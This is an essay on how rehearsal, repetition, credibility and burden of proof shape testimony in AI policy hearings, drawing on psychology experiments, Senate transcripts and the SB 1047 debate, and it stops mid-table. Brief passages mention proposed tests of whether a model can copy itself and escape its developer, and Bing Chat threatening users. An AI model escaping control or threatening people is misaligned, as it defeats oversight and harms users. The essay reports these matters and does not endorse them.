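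The effect was small, at d = 0.13 by Silva and colleagues' estimate. Using the standard conversion, which multiplies d by 1.81 to get the change in log odds, if students judged half of the hard-to-read statements true, they would judge about 56% of the easy ones true. Some later studies found much larger effects, but Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found none in two online experiments. Their participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation had worked, but didn't judge them any truer. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than people thought.

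The effect of repetition has held up much better. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they judge a list that mixes some of those statements with new ones, and they tend to rate the old ones truer. Ye and colleagues combined 182 such studies, which had 31,184 participants in total. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (g is nearly the same measure as d). An earlier meta-analysis had put it between 0.39 and 0.50. The correction matters because 96% of the studies in an earlier review had reported a significant result, which suggests that some nonsignificant results were never published.

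The table breaks down the effect by what happened when people first encountered a statement. The effect sizes come from Ye and colleagues, and the last column converts them in the same way as above.

| First encounter with the statement | g | Share judged true after repetition, if 50% when new |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 | 66% |
| People only read or heard it | 0.47 | 70% |
| People judged at once whether it was true | 0.10 | 55% |
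| People got no general warning | 0.44 | 69% |
| People got a warning that some statements were false | 0.34 | 65% |
| People had a cue that this source was unreliable | −0.73 | 21% |

These are raw averages of studies that also differed in other ways, and the last row rests on only 16 effect sizes. The gap between the two warning rows isn't statistically significant. A general warning seems to do little, but specific knowledge that a source is unreliable can make repetition backfire. The effect was also smaller for news headlines (0.17), perhaps because readers are already cautious about them.

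Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, but with diminishing returns. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising, but the largest increase came from the second exposure.

Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer even when they contradict what people already know, and that the effect can last for a month. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* is probably the closest experiment to a policy dispute. Its participants had a settled opinion on the subject, as many legislators do, but repetition still made the other side's claims more believable to them.

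### Polished lectures

Lectures are closer to testimony than trivia statements are, and the most famous experiment on them took place at a training course for American medical educators. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor, introduced him as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture for an hour on game theory in physician education. They wrote his script by adding contradictions, invented terms and irrelevant references to a popular science article. He delivered it with jokes and lively gestures, then took questions for half an hour. The live audience and two later groups who watched the film rated him favourably. According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, nobody noticed that the content was nonsense.

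The experimenters concluded that the audience had been seduced into thinking it had learned something. But the study had no comparison lecture and no test of learning. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of later research, describes how Ware and Williams tried to fix these problems. The same actor recorded lectures with high, medium or low amounts of relevant content, each in an expressive and a flat version. Students rated the expressive lectures well however little they covered, while ratings of the flat lectures depended on their content. Students also scored better on tests after the expressive versions, so lively delivery seems to have helped them learn as well as raising the lecturer's ratings.

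Two papers from 1982 weakened the original conclusion further. A meta-analysis of 12 such experiments found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the reverse was true of content. Marsh and Ware reanalysed the earlier data and found that expressiveness mostly affected how enthusiastic students thought the lecturer was, while how knowledgeable they thought he was depended on the content. Among students who had been promised money for correct answers, only content made a difference.

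Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students. Every group again rated the lecture highly. But when Peer and Babad added a direct question about learning, most students said they had learned nothing new. Students who already knew some game theory found the lecture meaningless but entertaining. Strømsø notes that about 30% still thought they had learned something.

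In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues filmed one instructor giving the same short scientific explanation twice, once smoothly and with eye contact, and once haltingly, hunched over notes. Students who watched the smooth version expected to remember more, but they remembered about as much as the others. Carpenter's *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors* used a 22-minute lecture and found that the smooth instructor got higher ratings and sometimes made students more confident, without necessarily teaching them more. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, also found that students felt surer but hadn't learned more. Deslauriers (2019) randomly assigned physics students to polished lectures by highly rated instructors or to classes where they worked through problems. The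 students in the lectures learned less but felt that they had learned more.

These experiments don't separate fluency from confidence. *Effects of Lecture Fluency and Instructor Experience on Students' Judgments of Learning* (Carpenter, Northern and colleagues, 2020) defines a fluent lecture as smooth, confident and well polished, so an instructor who was smooth but openly unsure might not have had the same effect. The researchers also measured how much students thought they had learned, which is different from whether they believed the lecturer. The result still matters for a hearing, because a senator who feels she understands how an AI model works has less reason to ask another question.

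### Rehearsed testimony about AI

No study has isolated the effect of fluency in AI hearings. Any estimate has to combine laboratory results with guesses about who prepares more.

In media training, speakers learn a few short answers and practice returning to them under hostile questioning. Academics are instead trained to state the conditions under which each claim fails. Large companies can pay for coaching and mock hearings, while most professors testify without either. But professors lecture for a living, and advocacy groups are often good at slogans. The gap in fluency is probably widest between a coached executive and a researcher who rarely speaks outside their field.

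Repeated slogans have the best evidence behind them of anything rehearsal produces. The exact wording doesn't seem to matter much, since Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between statements repeated word for word and those repeated in paraphrase. Several executives who each argue in their own words that regulation would help authoritarian rivals may therefore be reinforcing one claim. The second-exposure result suggests that a line gains most when it first reappears, perhaps in a newspaper article the week after the hearing. A critic can rebut the line without much fear of strengthening it. In the few experiments where people first met a claim with a qualifier such as "it is unlikely that", repetition made the claim seem less true.

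Vivid analogies may well help an audience follow an argument, but the evidence that concrete wording makes a claim more believable is weak. Henderson tried to replicate that effect in two thesis experiments and found none large enough to matter.

Jargon makes a message harder to process, which should make people less likely to believe the speaker. But it may also make a technology seem newer and more impressive, as the hard-to-read font did for the product. Text that is hard to read can also make what it describes seem more difficult. In an experiment reported in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, people who read exercise instructions in an awkward font expected the exercise to take longer than people who read them in a plain one. If that carries over to legislation, a testing requirement explained in dense legal language might sound more burdensome than it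 is. This would hurt the side proposing the rule, which in AI policy is usually the critics.

Fluency may matter most on a panel, where listeners can compare speakers. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, studied photographs that illustrate a claim without giving evidence for it, such as a bowl of macadamia nuts beside a claim about the nuts' evolutionary family. The photographs made claims seem truer when the same people saw some claims with photographs and some without, but had no effect when one group saw only illustrated claims and another saw only plain ones. Wänke and Hansen (2015) review this kind of comparison in *Relative Processing Fluency*. By analogy, a professor's halting delivery would do more damage if she spoke straight after a rehearsed executive than if she testified alone.

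### Whether legislators are harder to sway

Paying people for correct answers eliminated the Dr. Fox effect, but Ye and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't eliminate the repetition effect. The likely reason is that students who listened carefully could tell that a lecturer was saying very little. Careful attention doesn't help someone decide whether it takes 60 days for a house fly to become a great-grandmother, one of the statements that Silva and colleagues used. At an AI hearing, a staffer can check a claim about what a bill requires by reading the bill, but careful attention is much less help with a claim about what AI will do for medicine in ten years.

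Congressional staff are probably better protected from the repetition effect than the members they work for, because part of their job is to ask whether a claim is right when they first come across it. In the experiments, asking this nearly removed the effect. But Ye and colleagues note that the protection appears to fade after about two days, and bills take months. Members have many other subjects to cover and may hear a witness's main claim several times without ever having to say whether they believe it.

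Legislators have practice with polished speakers, and people can learn to distrust statements that are easy to take in. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether easy statements were true and learned after each one whether they were right. Every false statement was in clear print and every true one in faint print. Afterwards, when participants judged statements whose truth they didn't know, they trusted those in faint print more. Years of smooth assurances from social media executives may have taught some senators a similar lesson, although senators get much slower feedback than the participants did. Silva and colleagues also tried to teach people to distrust repeated statements and found this harder. A senator who has learned to be wary of a polished witness may therefore still be persuaded by a claim that many witnesses have repeated.

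## Expertise and vested interest

Source credibility is how competent and trustworthy an audience considers a speaker. A speaker who learned a subject by building a business on it can seem competent but not trustworthy. A company that trained an AI model knows more about that model than anyone else, and also has the most to gain if legislators believe the model is safe.

Americans rate AI scientists lower on trustworthiness than on competence. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel to score scientists in several fields from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.56) than on competence (3.65 against 3.91). Their lowest score was 2.33, for unintended consequences, where a low score means that people expect their work to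 cause some. The panel rated academics as well as company researchers, so executives alone might score differently.

### What inside knowledge is worth

Developers can fairly argue that their knowledge is real and hard to get elsewhere. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman said OpenAI had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 after training it. He also suggested testing whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Senator John Kennedy treated the witnesses as experts. He asked each for two or three rules they would enact and told them this was their chance "to tell us how to get this right". He then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer them. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

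Committees lose useful information when they ignore such witnesses. In the earlier cheap-talk example, a committee that ignored the biased company would always choose a strictness of 0.5. Listening to the company's two vague words, "low" and "high", cuts the committee's average squared error by 63%.

How much weight an interested expert deserves depends on both competence and honesty. Suppose an executive's private judgement about whether a testing rule would do harm is right 90% of the time. Half the time the executive reports that judgement, and otherwise says the rule would do harm because that suits the company. The executive will then call the rule harmful 95% of the time if it is and 55% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 95/55, or about 1.7, so the claim should raise an undecided senator's probability that the rule is harmful from 50% to 63%. The same claim from a professor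 with no stake, who is right only 70% of the time, has a ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, and should raise it to 70%. In this example the professor's claim deserves more weight even though the executive knows more, but the executive's claim is still useful evidence.

Critics reply that outsiders can't tell how often the company shades the truth, because they can't check its claims about unreleased systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes became aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. According to the paper, the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were widely available before 2020, but developers have since become more selective about what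 they release. A legislator who relies on inside knowledge therefore gets only what the company chose to share, except where outside evaluators have their own access.

Knowing how a model works is also different from knowing what a law would do. An engineer may be the best person to judge whether a test would catch a dangerous model, but no better than a well-read staffer at predicting whether requiring the test would drive start-ups abroad. Developers testify about both, and a senator impressed by their technical answers may give too much weight to their predictions about the law.

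### Arguing against one's own interest

Listeners can reduce some of this uncertainty by noticing when speakers argue against their own interests. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. People would expect a criminal to want weaker enforcement, so his arguing for stronger enforcement suggests that he means it.

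The same executive shows why this is a sensible way to listen. Suppose the executive says that the testing rule would do good, which is bad for the company. The executive says this only when reporting honestly, which happens 45% of the time if the rule is good and 5% of the time if it isn't. The ratio of 9 raises the senator's confidence that the rule is good from 50% to 90%. The ratio would still be 9 if the executive were honest only a tenth of the time, because honesty scales both percentages by the same factor. When speakers argue against their own interest, the weight of their statement therefore depends only on their competence, which is high among insiders.

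Doctors also seem to gain trust when they advise against their own financial interest. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a study of how British health professionals declare their interests, describes American experiments, mostly about financial advice, in which knowing about a conflict of interest reduced people's trust even when the advice was good and the adviser's interests matched theirs. The exception was a doctor whom people trusted more for disclosing a conflict while advising against a test that would have earned a fee.

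But the listener has to be right about the speaker's interest. If the criminal in the 1966 experiment had run a gang whose rivals were about to go to prison, he would have had a selfish reason to want tougher policing.

### Altman's two testimonies

In 2023 Altman appeared to argue against his own interest. He told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted required safety tests before a model's release and audits by independent experts. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked about licensing, he said he wanted it for the more powerful models that might follow, not for current ones. He said oversight should focus heavily on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*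 (2023). When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman answered that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

Two years later, in May 2025, Altman called prior approval "disastrous" at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. He was answering the chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, who had asked about a "heavy-handed" process (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He also said that AI standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, would be helpful but weren't needed, while the other three witnesses said they were. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took Altman to be suggesting that industry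 could be trusted to work out its own standards.

Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model is a form of prior approval, so the two testimonies conflict. They conflict a little less than they seem to, because Cruz asked about a "heavy-handed" process and Altman's 2023 proposal concerned future systems.

On a charitable reading, Altman meant what he said both times. Licensing would have bound OpenAI before almost anyone else, and Gary Marcus, the critic who testified alongside him, asked for something similar, a safety review before widespread deployment. Altman could have changed his mind in two years, and he gave a specific reason in 2025, when he told senators that European rules were delaying OpenAI's new models in Europe.

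A cynical explanation for Altman's support for licensing in 2023 is that it would have protected OpenAI from competitors. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one can, and a requirement that applied only to future systems would have cost OpenAI nothing in 2023. But OpenAI was an even stronger incumbent in 2025, so by this theory it should still have wanted licensing. Thezvi's guess that Altman was fitting in with a changed mood suggests a simpler explanation for both testimonies, that he told each committee roughly what it wanted to hear. The 2023 subcommittee was worried about repeating its failure on social media, and Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by attacking regulation. If this is right, a legislator can learn little from either statement about whether licensing is a good idea.

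A senator in 2023 couldn't have known whether licensing would hurt or help OpenAI. In the example above, Altman's call for licensing has a ratio of 9 if licensing would hurt OpenAI and 1.7 if it would help. A senator who thought the two equally likely should have used 2.3, the same ratio as for the professor with less knowledge and no stake. That figure is much closer to 1.7 than to 9 because a speaker who stands to gain would make the call far more often.

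Anthropic faces the charge that its warnings about AI are self-serving more persistently than OpenAI, because it has kept asking for regulation. In late 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay criticising people in technology who dismiss fears about AI. In response, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He also blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. As a venture capitalist, Sacks has interests of his own.

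There is some evidence against the charge. Anthropic opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation in 2025, while OpenAI and Google supported it. This put Anthropic at odds with the administration, whose Pentagon had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Taking an unpopular position when it could cost money is better evidence of sincerity than taking a popular one in front of a sympathetic committee. But a company might accept a few years of poor relations with Washington in exchange for rules that hold back its rivals for a decade, and the rules Anthropic wants could be good for both the public and Anthropic. Legislators can ask whether a bill exempts small firms, what compliance would cost a new entrant, and who would run the tests, without settling the question of motive.

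### Disclosing a conflict of interest

At the 2025 hearing, while explaining why America needed to win on products as well as chips, Altman admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit", an expression investors use for promoting what they already own. He added that he really did believe it. Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that listeners who hear such an admission will discount what follows by about the right amount.

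Experiments show that disclosing a conflict of interest often doesn't work as intended. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports three experiments with medical scenarios and one field experiment with real money at stake. Disclosure lowered people's trust in the advice, but it also made them worry that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation of dishonesty. *The paradox of disclosure*, a later review, describes how this social pressure can make people comply more even though they trust the adviser less. It adds that disclosure can also backfire when people take the conflict as a sign of expertise and trust the adviser more. In an American trial described in the British study, patients received letters about their doctors' conflicts of interest. Average trust didn't change, but about a fifth of the patients who still remembered the letter three months later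 said that they trusted their doctor more.

Social pressure probably matters less in a hearing, since senators are used to accusing witnesses and vote long after the witness has left. It may matter more when a junior staffer meets a company's policy team every month. The expertise effect seems more likely to carry over to hearings. A professor who discloses that she advises three AI companies admits a conflict of interest, but she also tells the committee that those companies value her opinion.

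Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in three experiments that advisers who would have to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them so that they would have nothing to declare. An academic offered a consulting contract can do this, but a chief executive can't. Disclosure rules for AI policy may therefore do more to keep outside experts independent than to help legislators weigh what executives tell them.

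The discount listeners apply may also wear off. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found in an experiment that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first saw it, but over time tended to separate the content from its source and accept it. A senator who rightly discounts an executive's prediction in May could half-remember it in October as something she has heard about the industry.

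### Where critics get their credibility

Critics who used to work for a developer can seem both competent and trustworthy, because they have inside knowledge and the company no longer pays them. Some have given up money to speak, which makes them hard to dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months, confidentiality agreements limit what they can reveal, and some leave with a grievance or join a competitor.

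Prize-winning scientists disagree about the dangers of AI, so an audience cannot decide whom to believe by prestige alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Yoshua Bengio have both warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who dismissed such fears while working for Meta. Scientists are also asked for advice outside their expertise. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus told a senator who wanted advice on global politics that it was "not my specialty", and told another who wanted advice on regulatory design that he was no expert on it.

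The industry pays for much of academic AI research, although academics look independent because no company employs them. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that most of the computer science faculty studied had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Accepting a grant doesn't make a professor a company spokesman, and critics of the industry receive this money too. These ties matter more when readers don't know about them. In 2024, seventeen researchers published an article arguing that far-reaching AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them had commercial ties that the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name the companies. The argument could still be right,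 but readers who took it for the view of seventeen disinterested academics gave it too much weight.

Critics who worry about an AI catastrophe depend heavily on a few rich donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have funded many groups that work on the risk, and both invested early in Anthropic. Opponents see a conflict of interest. Strict limits on AI would normally reduce the value of an AI investment, so the donations seem to go against the donors' financial interests, unless the limits would hurt Anthropic's competitors more. Many critics who focus on discrimination or surveillance have no connection to this money and resent its influence on the debate.

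An academic post doesn't guarantee that audiences will see a critic as disinterested. *There is not one public*, a study of scientists' credibility, cites a 2016 survey in which only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Politics also affects which scientists people believe. According to research cited in *Values in environmental research*, conservatives have more trust in scientists whose work serves economic production, and liberals have more trust in scientists who study the effects of production and new technology. If the same is true of AI, conservatives would probably be more inclined to trust a developer's engineers, and liberals to trust researchers on AI's harms. So far the political divide over AI scientists is small. Liberals' and conservatives' overall ratings of them differed by 0.28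 points in 2025, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023.

### Whom the public trusts

Recent surveys consistently find that Americans distrust AI companies, but differ on whether they distrust the government more. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 that asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The survey also found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that trust had fallen from 31% to 27% in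 a year, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. For its *AI Trust Report 2026*, Morning Consult (2026) took the share of people who trusted an institution to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who didn't.

| Survey | What the figures measure | Companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Trusted to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Little or no confidence | 59% | 67% |
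| Gallup, 2026 | Trust "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 27% (all businesses) | – |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Net trust to use AI responsibly | −14 (AI companies) | −28 |

Question wording probably explains much of the disagreement. People may think a company can use AI competently without wanting it to decide how everyone else uses it. None of the four surveys included a question about whom people believe when an executive and a critic disagree about a bill, so they measure attitudes that contribute to credibility more than the effect of credibility itself.

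Independent experts did much better in Anthropic's poll, at 43%, which is encouraging for academic critics. The word "independent" may account for part of that lead, and developers' allies in universities can claim the label too. Anthropic paid for the poll and published the finding that people trusted AI companies less than any other institution listed, which could pass for speaking against its own interest. But the poll also supported Anthropic's position, because 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and Anthropic published the results alongside its own proposal for mandatory independent testing.

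These figures support the view that critics now have the advantage, at least with the public. But critics can't fully use it, because most of them want the government to act. Someone who distrusts OpenAI but distrusts Congress a little more could agree with everything a critic says about the companies and still oppose the critic's bill.

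## What each side has to prove

Someone who distrusts both AI companies and Congress still has to decide what should happen when neither side proves its case. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that situation. In court, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains, a judge who finds the evidence insufficient or contradictory must still decide the case, and rules against the party that had to prove the unproven fact. Each party normally has to prove its own claims, with some exceptions that protect weaker parties such as consumers.

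If a bill doesn't get enough votes in Congress, existing law stays in place, so thin evidence hurts whoever wants the law to change. In AI policy, critics are usually the ones seeking change. The main exception is preemption, a federal measure that would stop states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report that Republican leaders twice failed to insert it into bills that Congress had to pass. OpenAI and Google had supported a ban on state rules, so keeping existing law worked against them.

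### Benefits to picture and harms to count

Developers mostly promise things that are easy to picture, such as a cure for a cancer or a patient tutor for every child, though nobody can check these promises yet. Many harms that critics describe are hard to see even while they are happening. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly lowers the chance of an interview by two percentage points for a million applicants. Twenty thousand people lose an interview, and none of them can tell that the tool was the reason. The harm shows up only in data that the employers and the tool's maker hold.

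Casper and colleagues give an example of this difficulty. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hateful statements about a group, but the model may still associate that group with different words and ideas, which is much harder to measure. Critics who warn of catastrophe have the opposite problem. The harm they describe is easy to picture, but it has never happened, so no one has data on it.

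Critics sometimes lack evidence because their opponents have it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. Many of these suits fail before trial because the people suing need evidence to justify discovery, the stage at which a court makes the other side hand over documents, but they need discovery to get that evidence.

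Opinions about a proposal also depend on what people think will happen without it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, asked voters about banning a local data centre. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% supported the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. This is reasonable, since a ban achieves less if safeguards would achieve much of the same, but each side then gains by persuading people that its version of the alternative is the realistic one.

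### The case for an evidence threshold

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, seventeen researchers, five of whom had undisclosed commercial ties, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

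They expected much more powerful and risky models soon, and wanted more research, more transparency from developers, and a system for detecting dangers early. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger an AI model adds beyond what people can already do with tools like search engines. Their most original proposal was to decide in advance which policy responses should follow from which discoveries. People who disagree about whether models will ever help terrorists build weapons might still agree on what to do if a test showed that one could.

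Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, noted that calls for evidence-based policy had suddenly increased and that many of the people making them doubted that AI could ever pose catastrophic risks. That is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't apply to everyone who signed the 2024 article, and it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

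Whether a high threshold makes sense depends on the cost of each possible mistake. A legislature can regulate against a risk that turns out not to be real, at cost C, or fail to regulate against one that is, at cost D. It should act when the probability that the risk is real is greater than

C / (C + D)

If needless regulation and a missed danger are equally bad, the threshold for regulating is 50% confidence. Requiring 90% means treating needless regulation as nine times as bad as a missed danger. That could be right for a ban on a useful product that might cause minor harm. It would be far too demanding for a reporting requirement that costs $10 million and might prevent $990 million of damage, where the threshold is 1%.

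This reasoning also supports taking unlikely catastrophes seriously. *Big bang, low bar* answers a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and asks how much evidence a danger of that size needs before it deserves attention. By the formula, it needs little. However, if D is large enough, almost any rule passes, including rules against imaginary dangers. Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil* and reject estimating the probability of such risks, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates. But if legislators decline to estimate a probability, the existing law stays in place, just as it would if they had estimated a low one.

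### The reply, step by step

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. They object to making regulation wait for it, and their argument has several steps.

They begin by arguing that the existing evidence is skewed, and not only because companies choose what to disclose. They cite a study which found that 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 stressed technical performance far more than user rights or ethics. They also note that Western researchers tend to study fairness in terms of race and gender, and so may overlook problems of caste and religion in India. The general point is convincing, but it doesn't show that the evidence understates every risk, because researchers who fear catastrophe also choose their own topics and have donors.

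They then argue that a clean record can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Even a vehicle that fails once in 25 flights has a 69% chance of completing nine in a row. But a vehicle that almost never fails would also complete nine in a row, so the clean record is weak evidence for either side.

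Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with AI ("substantive" regulation) from rules about how they do it ("process" regulation). In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. The researchers accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process goals, including registering the most advanced models with the government, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

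Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a design flaw by email, because the email can hurt the company in a later lawsuit.

They respond to the objection that fifteen requirements would burden developers by pointing out that the largest companies have already promised to do the most costly things on the list. Others object that disclosure would lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which they say is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

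The reply's best point is its distinction between process and substance, which fits the formula above because a less burdensome rule needs less evidence. But some process rules are burdensome. Registering a model takes some paperwork, while an outside assessment could delay a product if the law required it before release.

The two groups also agree more than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues wanted transparency too, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether governments should compel disclosure now, and about what counts as "highly committal", a phrase the 2024 article never defines.

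Some of that gap had closed by June 2025. After his veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, another of the seventeen. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats theory, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and notes that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. It recommends rules that would produce more evidence, including public transparency and incident reporting.

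Other proposals would move the burden of proof onto developers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes one that would have developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets the regulator's standard. The rationale is that developers know more about their models than regulators do. If developers had to make this case before releasing a model, weak evidence would delay the release rather than the regulation.

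A high standard of evidence favours companies when it applies to new rules but not to the claim that new rules would be ruinous.

### Tobacco and oil companies

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the origin of three quoted statements that the evidence didn't yet justify action. One is from a cancer doctor who spoke to Congress about tobacco in 1965. Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

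The similarity between the quotations proves less than it seems to, because someone who correctly doubted a false alarm would have used the same words. In all the historical cases that Casper and colleagues mention (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change), the doubters were wrong, so these cases can't show how often calls for more evidence are mistaken.

What the companies knew is a better basis for comparison. The California report describes a 1954 study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty, while research they had privately funded confirmed the danger. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked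 carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

AI developers often publicise the dangers of AI themselves. In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The California report notes that in early 2025 Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It added them that May because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary. The California report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

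These admissions weaken both the comparison and the companies' own calls for more evidence. A company that has published a test suggesting its model could help make a weapon can't easily tell a legislature that the danger is hypothetical. It can still argue that a particular bill is a bad response. OpenAI did something like this in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 even though Altman had signed the extinction statement.

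A less flattering explanation, from a commentary in Undark, is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is far easier for developers than dealing with the harm AI is already causing. On this view, a developer can talk about extinction while staying quiet about discrimination or the effects of data centres. That would still differ from the conduct of the tobacco companies, which denied the main danger of their product. A closer parallel would be a developer that found a serious danger and hid it. As long as developers decide which results to publish, outsiders can't rule this out.

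### Short claims and long answers

False claims are often quicker to make than to correct. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini joked that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. He hadn't measured anything, but even a smaller ratio would matter in a hearing.

Suppose a senator has five minutes to question the executive and the professor about the testing bill. The executive says it would outlaw free, downloadable models, bankrupt start-ups, expose university labs to lawsuits and let China take the lead. Each claim takes 15 seconds to make, but the professor needs a minute to correct it. For the claim about downloadable models, she has to explain which models the bill covers, what it requires of their developers, and why publishing a model would remain legal.

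| Speaker | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Senator | Makes opening remarks and questions the executive | 75 |
| Executive | Makes four claims | 60 |
| Senator | Asks the professor to respond | 15 |
| Professor | Responds until time runs out | 150 |

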